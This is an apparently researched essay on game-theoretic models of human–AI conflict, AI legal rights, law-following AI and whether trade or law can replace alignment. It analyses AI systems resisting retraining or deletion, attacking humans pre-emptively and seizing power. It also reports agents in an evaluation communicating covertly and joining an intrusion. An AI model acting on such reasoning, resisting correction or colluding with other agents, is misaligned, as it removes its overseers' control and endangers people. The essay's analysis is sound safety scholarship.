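If the AI ignores humans, humans get 5,000 by attacking it and 3,000 by ignoring it. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by ignoring it. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Rose and Bill faced the same dilemma over their caps.

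Any numbers in the same order would give this result. The order reflects the assumptions that the winner gains resources the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some of what they are fighting over, and that striking first works better than defending. A war in which both sides strike destroys the most.

Property law matters because it lets an AI system's owner decide whether to replace or retrain it. A company gets more from a system whose goals overlap with its own by 80% than from one with 40% overlap, so it will want to replace or retrain the second. The company keeps the gains, but if the AI resists, everyone is in danger. Police and governments would support the owner, which gives the AI a reason to treat them as opponents too. The AI also has a reason to disable all its opponents permanently, because attacking one executive would only bring reprisals from everyone else.

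### Why punishment and protection fall short

Governments usually deter violence by threatening to punish it. Salib and Goldstein think such threats would fail against AI systems, because a system that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose.

Another option is to forbid people to delete or reprogram AI systems needlessly. Owners could still make them work almost entirely for human purposes. In this version of the game, humans choose between exploiting the AI and ignoring it, and the AI chooses between obeying and attacking. When humans exploit an obedient AI, the protection raises the AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The other payoffs stay the same. The AI now does better by obeying than by attacking (1,500 against 1,000), and humans do better by exploiting it than by ignoring it (3,500 against 3,000), so there is no war.

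But this peace is fragile. The AI must get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no level of protection would keep the peace, even though the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. Humans would also gain by withdrawing the protection later, since whatever it gives the AI comes out of their own payoff. An AI that expects this has a reason to attack first. Humans would also be in danger if they stopped exploiting the AI, because it could then get 5,000 by attacking them.

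### How trade changes the payoffs

Legal protection helps the AI at humans' expense, but trade can benefit both. An AI system might design a vaccine, for example, in return for time on a company's computers. Salib and Goldstein use these payoffs for a single exchange:

| | Without a court | With a court |
|---|---|---|
| **Both keep the bargain** | 3 each | 3 each |
| **One cheats** | 5 for the cheat, 0 for the victim | 2 each |
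| **Neither delivers** | 1 each | 1 each |

Without a court, the parties face Rose and Bill's dilemma again, so neither delivers. A court would make a party that cheats pay compensation, leaving both with 2 after legal costs. That is less than the 3 each would get by keeping the bargain, so both deliver.

A surprise attack gains 5,000 but ends the game. Each trade gains both sides only 3, but they can keep trading. After 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, and Salib and Goldstein conclude that peace yields more in the long run.

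That count treats gains years from now as certain, and as valuable as gains today. Suppose instead that after each exchange there is a probability p that the two sides will be able to trade again. The expected value of trading from now on is

3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3/(1 − p).

Peace is an equilibrium if this comes to at least 5,000, so p must be at least 0.9994. If the two sides trade once a day, each must think the chance that trade will end within a year is at most about 20%.

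The same formula applies if trade is certain to continue but each side values every exchange at a fraction p of the one before. Salib and Goldstein leave out this kind of discounting, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if p is 0.999, even an endless series of exchanges is worth only 3,000, so no number would be enough.

In this model, contracts also make the difference between peace and attack only when p is between 0.9994 and 0.9998. Below 0.9994, the two sides would attack even with contracts. Above 0.9998, they would have a reason to keep the peace without contracts, because peace without trade gives each side 1 per round, which is worth 1/(1 − p) in total, or more than 5,000. Larger gains from trade would widen the range. If each exchange were worth 30, for example, peace with contracts would require p to be only 0.994.

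Even when trade is valuable enough, war is still possible. Writing V for the value of future trade to each side, the game becomes:

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | Humans 1,000, AI 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans trade** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | Humans V, AI V |

If V is above 5,000, trading is the best response to a peaceful opponent, but attacking is still the best response to an attack. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. What each side should do depends on how much it trusts the other. If it thinks the other will trade with probability q, trading is worth qV and attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q), so trading is better if q is above 1,000/(V − 4,000). When V is 5,001, each side must be more than 99.9% sure that the other is peaceful. When V is 6,000, it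 must be more than 50% sure, and when V is 14,000, more than 10%.

Salib and Goldstein think that legal rights could help with this problem of trust even if the rights didn't change the payoffs, because granting them would show AI systems that people intended to trade.

### Whether small contracts can do what a peace treaty can't

If a company signs a contract to provide computer time and then refuses, a court can order it to provide the computers. Courts could not enforce a contract between humans and AI systems not to attack each other, even though such a contract might seem simpler. If one side broke it and won, there would be no court left to hear the case, and perhaps nobody left to bring it.

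Small contracts solve only part of the problem, though. A court can enforce each exchange, but it can't punish a successful attack. The prospect of losing trade deters an attacker, so peace lasts only as long as that trade is worth more than victory. Salib gave Filan the example of the United States and Guatemala. The US could seize Guatemala's natural resources without much military difficulty, but fighting has a cost and Guatemalans are happy to sell their coffee, so Guatemala is safe without a court's protection.

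Filan suggested that reputation might be enough without courts, and he is right in the two-player model. As in Rose and Bill's repeated game, the fear of losing later exchanges prevents cheating if p is at least one half, which is far below the 0.9994 needed to prevent war. So if the two sides have enough future trade to keep them from fighting, they also have enough to keep them honest.

Salib's reply depends on there being many people and firms. He thinks reputation works well among people who deal with each other often, but less well between strangers. A customer could cheat an AI system, and so could its owner, by taking everything it had earned. Under current law, that money would belong to the owner anyway.

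This is why Salib and Goldstein add property rights and the right to sue over harm (tort). They cite Portugal, where the Inquisition confiscated the assets of the merchants it arrested and used those assets to find more victims. Foreigners who had lent money to those merchants couldn't recover it, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese traders.

### More than two players

Salib told Filan that the model was very simple, with only two players and no discounting. In reality, the humans include rival companies and governments. A company might gain a lot by attacking its own AI system and bear only a small part of the loss if all trade between humans and AI systems ended. Trade could therefore be valuable enough to keep humanity as a whole at peace, but not enough to stop every company from attacking.

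The number of players on the AI side is also unclear. Salib and Goldstein think that millions of copies of one system might act as a single player if they had identical goals and could coordinate. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AI systems should own the computing resources they need and their own weights, the numbers that determine how they behave. But it leaves open how to tell one AI agent from another when they can copy themselves. Courts couldn't enforce a contract without knowing which copies had to honour it.

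The starting game may also be less hostile than the model assumes. Suppose that AI systems still need people to run power stations and replace broken hardware, and that people have come to rely on AI systems to run supply chains. A surprise attack might then be worth only 2,500 to either side, less than the 3,000 from peace. The game would already be a stag hunt, even without new rights for AI systems. But this requires each side to depend on the other. If the AI systems could manage alone and still get 5,000 by attacking, they would attack, and humans who foresaw this would attack too. Mutual dependence might therefore keep the peace only until AI systems could build and repair their own machines.

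### If both sides expect trade to end

Filan pressed Salib on what would happen if AI systems improved much faster than people. Both sides might foresee a day when the AI systems could take everything at little cost. Humans would then want to strike before that day, and the AI systems would want to strike before the humans did. Salib agreed that if both sides could predict a date in the near future when trade would stop being worthwhile, the model implies war now. (Goldstein has written a separate paper on whether humans and AI systems will go to war.)

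A three-round example in Salib and Goldstein's appendix avoids this problem only because it fixes the total for a surprise attacker at 10, no matter how much the attacker has already earned. Each exchange is worth 4 to each side, so three exchanges bring 12 and neither side attacks. If an attacker could keep the 8 from the first two exchanges, attacking in the third round would bring its total to 18. Both sides would then plan to attack in the last round, which would give each a reason to attack in the round before, and so on back to the first.

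So the argument works only if both sides believe that trade could continue indefinitely, which depends largely on whether human work keeps its value to AI systems. Filan pointed out that people might therefore be safer not knowing whether it will. Salib thought it was probably better on balance to know more about the future, since people and AI systems could use the years of peace to shape it. For instance, people could grant rights on condition that AI systems accept rules that slow AI progress.

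### Whether rights would make AI systems more dangerous

An AI system with property could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that in their model a moderately powerful system without rights attacks anyway, so at worst rights delay the war. They accept that delay could leave people worse off, because people might have some chance of winning an early war but none after the AI system has used its wealth to become far more powerful.

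The strength of this reply depends on how likely war would be without rights. Suppose humans would have an even chance of winning an early war and no chance of winning a late one. If an early war is certain without rights, humanity has a 50% chance of survival, and granting rights helps as long as the risk of a late war is below 50%. But if the chance of an early war is only 20%, humanity has a 90% chance of survival without granting rights, and granting them helps only if the risk of a late war is below 10%. The case for rights is therefore much weaker for anyone who doubts that withholding them would lead to war.

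Salib and Goldstein would reduce the risk by attaching duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems to improve their own abilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and require them to report how they use computing power. They would also withhold some rights that people have, including privacy and the right to reproduce freely, since an AI system can copy itself so easily. Penalties could then work because the AI systems would have something to lose. A court could fine them or bar them from some kinds of business. The fines would have to reflect how much a violation helped an AI system gain power, even if the violation had done no harm yet.

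People could also make war less attractive to AI systems. Salib and Goldstein suggest a shutdown system that works only some of the time, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Losing those chips might hurt AI systems badly while doing much less harm to people.

It is harder to say how much control people could keep. Salib told Filan that under the proposal AI systems would need some protection against being switched off, and developers could no longer decide everything the systems do. He would still allow monitoring to catch lawbreaking, unless it was so burdensome that AI systems preferred to leave the market. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to the fear that rights would outlaw an emergency shutdown. It argues that the law could weigh an AI system's rights against human safety and settle conflicts between them through due process,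 as it does with human rights.

Companies might also stop building AI systems they couldn't own, or move to countries where they could own them. Salib suggested an AI system could owe its developer a share of its revenue, perhaps 15% or 20%, until investors had earned 100 times their money. He and Filan noted that this would act as a tax on trade with AI systems, so some exchanges would no longer be worth making and peace would be worth a little less.

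### When to grant the rights

Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before AI systems become moderately powerful. They think it is safer to act too early than too late, since people may not know exactly when that point is near. People could still control a weak system after giving it rights. Acting early would also send a more convincing signal, because people would be paying for work they could have forced the AI systems to do.

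Letting AI systems own property and make contracts could be hard to reverse once they had become part of everyday economic life. Salib and Goldstein doubt this. They expect that people would quickly unite against AI systems that tried to seize power or caused a disaster, and that the AI systems' legal rights wouldn't prevent that.

But this reassurance makes the rights less credible to AI systems. A peaceful AI system would have to consider that people might take its property because of something another system did. In the model, that possibility lowers p, the chance that trade will continue, and p has to be very close to 1 for peace to be worthwhile.

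## The case for shared rules instead of shared values

Salib and Goldstein would use law to make trade between humans and AI systems safe. Robin Hanson gave law a larger role. In 2009 he argued that in the long run, humans and future robots (including AI systems) most need a law that both can accept, and that agreement on values matters much less. He thought most of the two dozen experts at a workshop that year had overlooked this when they agreed that future robots must have the right values.

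### Hanson's argument and Grace's reply

Hanson asked readers to imagine having to move to another country. Most would want one with demand for their skills, cheap goods and little danger of robbery or murder. Few would choose by looking up how its people answered survey questions about values. He thought people should choose immigrants and robots in much the same way. Values would still matter a little. For example, newcomers who love hiking crowd the trails, but newcomers who share the locals' taste in food give shops a reason to stock more of it.

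Hanson argued that as long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be law-abiding and as capable as possible, because capable robots make better trading partners. What robots want matters little if they get it mainly through voluntary exchange. Once robots far surpass people, choosing what kind of robots to have is more like choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have little work to sell, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson expected that people could live comfortably on income from their property, provided that robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves.

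The researcher Katja Grace replied that it depends on what "shared values" means. Two agents who each want pleasure for themselves share a value in one sense, but it gives neither a reason to help the other. The same is true of Ord's Mary and Susan, who each put their own family first. An AI system could instead want a particular person to have pleasure, which Grace thought would be far better in principle than trading with a system that didn't care. People gain a lot from trading with the world economy, but they would gain much more if everyone in it wanted above all to please them.

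Grace still agreed with Hanson that law would and should get more attention, because rules are easier to check than values. It is hard to predict what a much smarter agent would do with a given set of values, and therefore hard to infer its values from its behaviour. She compared AI systems to companies. Outsiders struggle to learn whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, and they have almost no chance of learning whether its policy on breaks is the best one according to some agreed set of values. The people who build an AI system may know what values they tried to give it, but everyone else has to trust them.

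Grace is right that care is worth more than trade, especially to people with nothing to sell. Someone who owns nothing gets no income under Hanson's law, but an AI system that wanted them to flourish would look after them anyway. Hanson is right that agents can keep a common law without agreeing on what is good, and Grace's point about checking strengthens his case. She thought that if a single AI system almost immediately became powerful enough to control everything, its values would probably matter most, but she expected rules to matter more if AI improved in steps and no agent became more powerful than the rest of society for a long time.

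### How rules can hold without a central enforcer

Hanson assumed that the law would hold. Hadfield and Weingast (2011) point out in *What is Law?* that economists usually assume a government enforces it. Other scholars assume that people like to obey rules, but Hadfield and Weingast note in later work that this does not explain where that preference comes from. Neither assumption is safe for agents that may have no government above them and no preference for obeying rules. The model in *What is Law?* makes neither assumption.

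A seller trades with two buyers in repeated rounds, with no final round. Each buyer pays in advance. Sometimes the seller can cut its costs in a way that makes the goods worthless to one of the buyers. There are no courts or police, and the buyers don't care about each other. All they can do is refuse to buy for a round.

The buyers also disagree about what counts as cheating. One who keeps very little stock may find a late delivery useless, while another would hardly notice the delay. Neither the seller nor the other buyer can predict these judgements. So if each buyer boycotted the seller over whatever she personally considered cheating, the seller wouldn't know what to avoid and the other buyer wouldn't know when to join in.

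Hadfield and Weingast therefore add an institution that publicly classifies acts as wrongful or not, so that everybody has the same answer about whether the seller cheated. The institution could be a court, a merchants' guild or a group of village elders, and it has no power to punish anyone.

Suppose a seller trades with two buyers each round. The goods are worth 10 to each buyer, the price is 6, and proper delivery costs the seller 3. Everyone values a gain in the next round at 0.9 times the same gain now. The seller saves 3 by cheating one buyer. If only that buyer boycotts in the next round, the seller loses a profit of 3, which is worth 2.7 now, so it still gains by cheating. If both buyers boycott, it loses 5.4, which is more than it saved. Punishment therefore deters the seller only if the buyers coordinate, so one of them must punish a wrong done to the other.

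Suppose the seller gets a chance to cheat a buyer in 20% of rounds and always takes it. She can then expect 0.8 × 10 − 6 = 2 per round, so she would rather keep buying than stop, and she loses 2 by boycotting for one round. Her gain from the boycott depends on how closely the common rule matches her own view of cheating. Let r be the share of the acts she considers cheating that the rule also forbids. If the boycott makes the seller obey the rule from then on, she gains 0.2 × 10 × r = 2r in every later round. Those gains are worth 18r now, so she joins the boycott if 18r is more than 2, or r is more than one ninth.

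In general, a buyer joins a boycott that she expects to work if

rθV × δ/(1 − δ) > (1 − θ)V − P.

Here θ is her chance of being cheated in a round, V is what the goods are worth to her, P is the price, and δ is the present value of one unit in the next round. The left side is the value of the seller obeying the rule in future, and the right side is what she gives up by not buying now.

The rule can be far from the one she would have chosen. The more often the seller cheats, the worse a rule she will support. If he cheats 30% of the time instead of 20%, she needs r to be only one twenty-seventh. But she also has to care about the future. If she valued each round only half as much as the one before, no rule would be good enough for her to support.

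She also needs to expect the other buyer to join. If r is one half, the buyers' payoffs, compared with never boycotting, are these:

| | B boycotts | B buys |
|---|---|---|
| **A boycotts** | A 7, B 7 | A −2, B 0 |
| **A buys** | A 0, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

This is a stag hunt, like the choice between trade and attack once trade is valuable enough. Each buyer should boycott if she thinks there is more than a two-in-nine chance that the other will. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that punishment by third parties turns a problem of cooperation into one of coordination. The parties no longer have to resist the temptation to cheat, but they have to agree on whom to punish and when.

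One buyer may also have to start the legal order by boycotting alone. In one version of the model, buyer A does this for a round and announces which rule she is following, and B can join her in the next round. A gives up two rounds of buying, so she needs a rule that suits her better than if she were joining someone else's boycott. With the same numbers, r must be above 0.23 if she is certain that B will join, and above 0.47 if she thinks there is an even chance.

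A threat to boycott could still be empty. Once the seller has cheated, the loss is in the past, and each buyer would save 2 by shopping as usual. The buyers boycott anyway to show that they still support the rule. Their views of it can change, and neither can see whether it still suits the other. If one of them fails to boycott, everybody concludes that the rule no longer suits her, so the other buyer stops taking part and the seller goes back to cheating.

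Hadfield and Weingast use this to explain why law has some familiar features. Rules have to be stable and general enough that people can predict how they will apply to new cases. The institution has to be neutral and open to argument from people with unusual needs, or some people will stop helping to punish rule-breakers. The theory fits places where law seems to have worked without a central enforcer, such as medieval Iceland and California during the Gold Rush. In a later paper, which Econlib summarises, they argue that even a government can't sustain the rule of law without a lot of private enforcement.

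The model assumes that a boycott fails if even one buyer doesn't join, a weakness that matters for Hanson's argument. In a market with thousands of buyers, one buyer's absence would change little, so each would be tempted to leave the punishing to others.

The rule also needs to benefit only the people whose help is needed to punish violations. Hadfield and Weingast imagine adding a third buyer, C, to a market where A and B can deter the seller from cheating by themselves. If A and B belong to an elite and C is a peasant, A and B could maintain a rule that never counts cheating a peasant as wrong. Hadfield and Weingast suspect that rules written for people in general are more likely to win support than rules that name individuals. But "human" is also a general category, so a rule could exclude humans without naming individuals. Hanson's retirees would be in C's position if AI systems could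 keep order among themselves without human help.

### Society as a patchwork

The two buyers have little in common except a rule. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) think that whole societies work in a similar way. In their view, the members of a society want different things, and it stays together because they have ways of settling conflicts. They don't see these conflicts as misunderstandings between people who share the same deep goal.

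The central idea is appropriateness, the sense of what a person should do, say or wear in a given setting. Among strangers, it rests on conventions and sanctions. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because others have done it before. A sanction is anything that expresses approval or disapproval, from a frown to a prison sentence. Behaviour becomes a norm when people throughout a large group approve of it, or disapprove of the alternative, by convention. Norms can be explicit, such as laws and proverbs, or hard to put into words, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation.

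*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares society to a patchwork quilt, an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty. The patches are communities with their own values, and the stitches are conventions and institutions. For instance, opposing parties in a legislature can debate and pass laws without agreeing on much, as long as they follow its procedures. Leibo and colleagues reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information would end up with the same values. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt this, but they emphasize trade rather than institutions.

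People may follow rules they dislike because they think a judge's ruling was reached fairly, fear the police, benefit from the system as a whole, or are used to complying. This plausibly describes how divided societies stay together, but it doesn't show that the result is good for everyone in them. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that norms can also stabilise bad behaviour, and that peaceful coexistence often depends on widely held procedural norms and on condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. They regard these norms as human inventions rather than timeless truths, but coexistence would still rely on some agreement about values.

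For AI, they recommend giving systems more information about their setting, letting communities shape the norms of the systems they use, having systems keep learning from approval and disapproval, and dividing authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant would be out of place from a technical support assistant, so no single standard of behaviour works for both.

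### Keeping the peace out of interest or conviction

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished two ways in which people with different values can live under common rules. A modus vivendi is like a treaty between rival states. Each side keeps it because breaking it would harm its own interests, and if that changed, it would pursue its own goals even where this hurt the other side. In an overlapping consensus, each side supports the rules for moral reasons drawn from its own outlook. A religious believer might defend freedom of worship because she thinks God wants faith to be free, and an atheist might defend it because he values independent thought.

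Toleration that depends on a balance of power can look the same as an overlapping consensus until power shifts. Rawls's example of the first was sixteenth-century Europe, where Catholics and Protestants both thought that a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy, so whichever side became strong enough had a reason to end toleration. In an overlapping consensus, a group that grows stronger still has its own reasons to keep the rules.

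Hadfield and Weingast's buyers have a modus vivendi, meaning they support the rule only as long as it serves their interests. Hanson's proposal looks stable on the same basis while people and AI systems need each other. Once AI systems are far stronger, people would be safer under an overlapping consensus, in which each side supports the rules because of its own values. That requires AI systems whose values give them a reason to respect people's rights, though those values wouldn't have to match human ones.

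### AI systems that obey the law

Developers could try to build respect for the law into AI systems directly. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) note that people use computers to commit crimes, and that an AI agent able to do an expert's computer work could do the same. They therefore want developers to design agents that obey human laws. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, says the proposal's main innovation is to give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons with full rights. Salib and Goldstein's proposal starts with rights and then attaches duties to them.

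Shared rules matter most where AI agents would hold public power. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that before governments give agents such power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when told to break it. Today, an official who wants to break the law usually needs staff who are willing to help. Agents that obeyed every order would remove that obstacle.

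In the discussion of *Law Following AI 1*, an earlier LessWrong post, a critic suggested giving AI systems the right values instead, arguing that a system that follows human preferences will obey any obviously good law anyway, if the law is good in all circumstances. The reply was that most people would still rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it and pursue their own objectives. The post also proposed that AI systems follow only a defined set of rules, not every law. Neither argument settles the matter, because the critic assumes that developers can give a system the right preferences, and Grace worried that nobody else could tell whether they had.

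*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader research programme with three parts. The first is to have AI systems comply with the law, either the law that would apply to a human in the same position or new laws that bind AI systems themselves. An AI agent writing an advertisement would then avoid fraudulent claims even if the law on fraud covered only people. The second is to use legal methods of interpretation when an AI system's instructions are vague or don't fit a new case. The third is to borrow legal structures. The law of agency, for example, sometimes requires an employee to ask for clarification before acting, and limits which tasks she may delegate.

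Kolt and colleagues see several advantages in using law to align AI systems. In a democracy, law comes from a public process, while companies write most of the rules that AI systems now follow. Courts have tested it in real disputes, and when legislators change it, the standard for AI systems changes too. But Kolt and colleagues call legal compliance necessary but not sufficient, and want other work on alignment to continue. Hanson went further and thought a good law would make most differences in values unimportant.

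### Identifying and governing AI agents

A law can't bind agents that nobody can identify. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that most work on AI governance asks what the rules should be and neglects the systems needed to make and apply them. She gives three examples of such systems: a register of the most advanced AI models, a way to register and identify autonomous agents, and regulatory markets, in which private companies develop and sell regulatory services.

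*Positive Alignment* (2026) compares registering agents to the introduction of surnames and citizenship, which made it easier for people to trade and for states to tax them. It describes two ways to hold a registered agent accountable. The law could make its developer or owner strictly liable for whatever it does, or it could let the agent act as a legal person, perhaps with resources of its own to meet its obligations. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the companies that build the agents shouldn't run the register, because they would have a conflict of interest.

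Even registered agents may be hard to punish. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, notes that human institutions often rely on lasting identities and reputations, while an operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an AI agent. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a seller that could return under a new name after cheating would have no reason to fear a boycott. Törnberg therefore proposes holding identifiable people or organisations responsible and keeping records of what each agent did and which model it ran on.

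Törnberg also wants institutions to set the terms on which agents cooperate. In a scientific journal for AI agents, for example, operators would earn credits by reviewing papers and spend them to submit their own. This would discourage anyone from flooding the journal with papers without reviewing others, but it might also encourage superficial reviews, so the journal could have the reviews checked too. He presents his principles as hypotheses because AI agents may not respond to incentives as people do, and he proposes testing the principles by giving matched groups of agents different rules.

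Agents can develop conventions that make their group more effective but do nothing to protect outsiders, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was running about 1,200 AI agents in internal cybersecurity evaluations, and they were supposed to work in isolation. Törnberg recounts that they found an unauthorised way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and formed shared conventions. About 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information about the evaluation.

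### Who writes the rules, and when the rules fail

The case for law is strongest when the people it affects have a say in making it. AI systems may weaken that say. Kolt and colleagues note that AI systems could increasingly help to draft legislation, interpret it and write court opinions. These systems would then shape the law that is supposed to control them, much as an industry sometimes captures its regulator. Kolt and colleagues suggest limiting their role in lawmaking and keeping the important decisions with people. Even then, somebody has to decide which country's law applies to an agent whose developer, servers and users are in different countries.

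Some laws have supported slavery, racial discrimination and genocide, and Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned AI system clearly wouldn't obey them. Other cases are less clear, such as a tax that mainly hurts a minority with too little political power to change it. If AI systems choose which laws to follow, people can no longer rely on the law applying equally to everyone, but a bad government gains perfectly obedient helpers if those systems never resist a law. Kolt and colleagues suggest international human rights as a possible standard. But an AI system that refuses to carry out an unjust law needs some view of justice that doesn't come from that law, so rules can't replace values in these cases.

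More often, the law has no rule for a situation, or has one that fits badly. It covers only a small part of what a community cares about. Legislators also wrote it for people, who are slow and few compared with AI agents. A practice that is harmless when one trader uses it could disrupt a market if a great many agents used it at once. Perfect obedience can cause trouble too, because lawmakers expect only partial enforcement. Most people would want a driver to break the speed limit in a medical emergency, but a self-driving car might refuse. A very capable system could also obey the letter of the law while finding loopholes that no human lawyer had noticed.

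### Why a strong agent would comply

If an AI system could ignore every penalty, the reasons for obeying in Hadfield and Weingast's model would no longer apply to it. In the numerical example, the seller obeys because it would lose 5.4 from a double boycott. A seller that could simply take the goods and money it wanted would lose nothing from a boycott.

Leibo and colleagues want to stop any agent or coalition from becoming that strong. They expect many agents to seek power, and would divide authority among many centers that can monitor and sanction one another. In case AI systems become able to manipulate or ignore people's feedback, they propose designing decentralised feedback mechanisms that get stronger when someone tries to manipulate them. This proposal describes what the mechanisms would have to achieve, but not how to build them. Dividing power among AI systems protects people only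 if some of those systems have a reason to defend them. Otherwise the systems could keep one another in check and still agree to leave people out.

Kolt and colleagues discuss a different possibility, from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A person can obey the law to avoid punishment or accept it as a standard for her own conduct, which Hart called the internal point of view. An AI system that accepted the law this way would obey it even when nobody could punish violations. Kolt and colleagues are hopeful that legal alignment could work for systems more capable than people, partly because law already governs multinational corporations and government bureaucracies. But those organisations consist of people whom courts can fine or imprison. If no court could punish an AI system, its developers would have to make respect for the law one of its values and then check whether they had succeeded.

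## The case that neither trade nor law replaces alignment

Trade and law both restrain an agent by giving it something to lose. Mohseni's November 2026 paper makes the fullest argument that this won't protect people from very capable AI. It examines the hope that people and AI systems will keep needing each other and so keep benefiting each other, a relationship biologists call mutualism. Mohseni argues that people can count on this only while they have leverage, meaning they supply something AI systems need or could seriously harm those systems. Without leverage, people stay as well off as they were before AI only if the systems care enough about them.

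### Two ways to judge a bargain

Most earlier work on bargaining between humans and AI compares peace with war, but Mohseni compares peace with life before AI. He calls a relationship mutualistic only if each side does better than it would if the other didn't exist. Bargaining guarantees only that each side does at least as well as it would if talks failed.

That is why Ben, in the earlier example, accepted a deal worth 40 units although he had lived on 45 before Ana arrived. The deal was peaceful and Pareto optimal, but it left him worse off than if they had never met. AI systems could put people in the same position without violence if, whenever there was no deal, the systems would outbid people for land and energy.

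Mohseni uses life before AI as the benchmark because the hope for mutualism is that people will gain. He doesn't claim that this benchmark is the right standard of fairness, and fairness might require giving people much more.

### The model

Humans and AI are two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources. If humans get a share x, their payoff is

1 − e^(−sx),

where s is the number of times more productive AI has made resources in human hands. Each extra unit is worth less to them than the one before. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1. Only the product of s and x matters, so afterwards they need a share of 1/s to match their old position. If AI makes resources four times as productive, a quarter is enough.

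The model describes the rest of the situation with these quantities:

- Capability, κ, is how much the AI achieves of its own goal with each unit of resources.
- Independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without human help. It runs from 0 to 1.
- The cost of conflict for humans, δ, is the fraction of their old payoff that they would lose if bargaining failed.
- The cost of conflict for the AI, γ, is the output it would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its potential output.
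- Bargaining power, p, covers other advantages, such as patience and speed.
- Care, α, is the weight the AI gives to the human payoff compared with its own goal. At 0 it cares only about its goal, and at 1 only about humans.

An AI that still needs people must leave them enough to keep their labour and institutions going, or its own productivity will fall. The parties agree on the Nash bargaining solution, weighted by their bargaining power.

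### What people can get from an AI that doesn't care

An AI that could produce 80% of its output alone gains only the other 20% from human help. If it doesn't care about people, it will give up at most a fifth of the resources for that help. The threat of conflict raises this limit, because the AI will also pay to avoid a loss. People can match their old position only if

1/s < 1 − θ + γ.

With s at 4, an AI that is 80% independent might leave people the 25% they need if it would lose 10% of its potential output in a conflict, because the limit is then 30%.

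A fully independent AI gains nothing from human help, so whether it shares resources with people depends only on how much it would lose in a conflict. Suppose it could produce 100 units with all the resources, or 75 if it left people a quarter of them. If it would lose 20 units in a conflict, it would still get 80 by refusing to share, so it won't leave them a quarter. If it would lose 30, it would get only 70, and the deal becomes possible. The AI will therefore accept this deal only if a conflict would lose it more than a quarter of its potential output.

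Even then, people might not get that quarter. Suppose the AI would lose 30 units in a conflict and people would lose half of their old payoff. Both sides would then prefer any deal that gives people between about 9.5% and 30% of the resources over conflict. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, people get about 19%. For that share to reach a quarter, the AI would have to lose about 46 units in a conflict. An AI with all the bargaining power would leave people 9.5%, which is worth no more to them than conflict.

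Capability doesn't appear in the condition directly, because a more capable AI gains more both from working with people and from doing without them. But the same threat matters less to a more capable AI. Losing 30 units of output is serious for an AI that can produce 100 and trivial for one that can produce 10,000.

Bargaining power matters even while the AI still needs people. In Mohseni's example, people need a third of the resources, and the AI's independence rises steadily from 10% to 100%. A deal that gives people a third remains possible until the AI is two-thirds independent. But the AI's bargaining power also grows, and people fall below their old position when it is only about 34% independent.

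Leverage also belongs to particular people. If an AI can buy the same thing from several groups, they undercut each other until the one that sells gets no more than it would without a deal. Competition between AI systems for human help raises the human share, but not above 1 − θ. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the chips and other inputs that AI depends on. Even if the AI doesn't care about this elite at all, they stay better off than before until it is 92% independent. Everyone else needs the AI to care about them a lot when it is only half independent. The gap comes from his assumption that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. With the elite's figures, they wouldn't need the AI to care about them at half independence either.

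The same model covers legal rights and shared law. They help people as long as breaking the rules would hurt the AI enough to deter it. For the law to hold after people lose their leverage, something else would have to enforce it. Other AI systems could do so, but people would then depend on how much those systems cared about them. Or the AI could be built to respect the law, which Mohseni counts as a form of alignment. If AI instead remains an obedient tool, people depend on whoever controls it.

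### How much care is enough

If an AI is fully independent and conflict would cost it nothing, it will leave resources to people only because it cares about them. When it also has all the bargaining power, people do better than before AI only if its care, α, is greater than

κ / (κ + s/e),

where e is about 2.718. The formula compares what one more unit of resources would achieve for the AI's goal with what it would do for people who are just at their old position. With s at 4, the threshold is 0.87 for a capability of 10, 0.985 for 100 and 0.9985 for 1,000.

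The exact figures depend on the units used for each payoff in the model, but the rise towards 1 does not. That rise depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to what people would gain from the same unit. If AI instead made resources more useful to people as fast as it became more capable itself, so that s always equalled κ, the threshold would stay at about 0.73.

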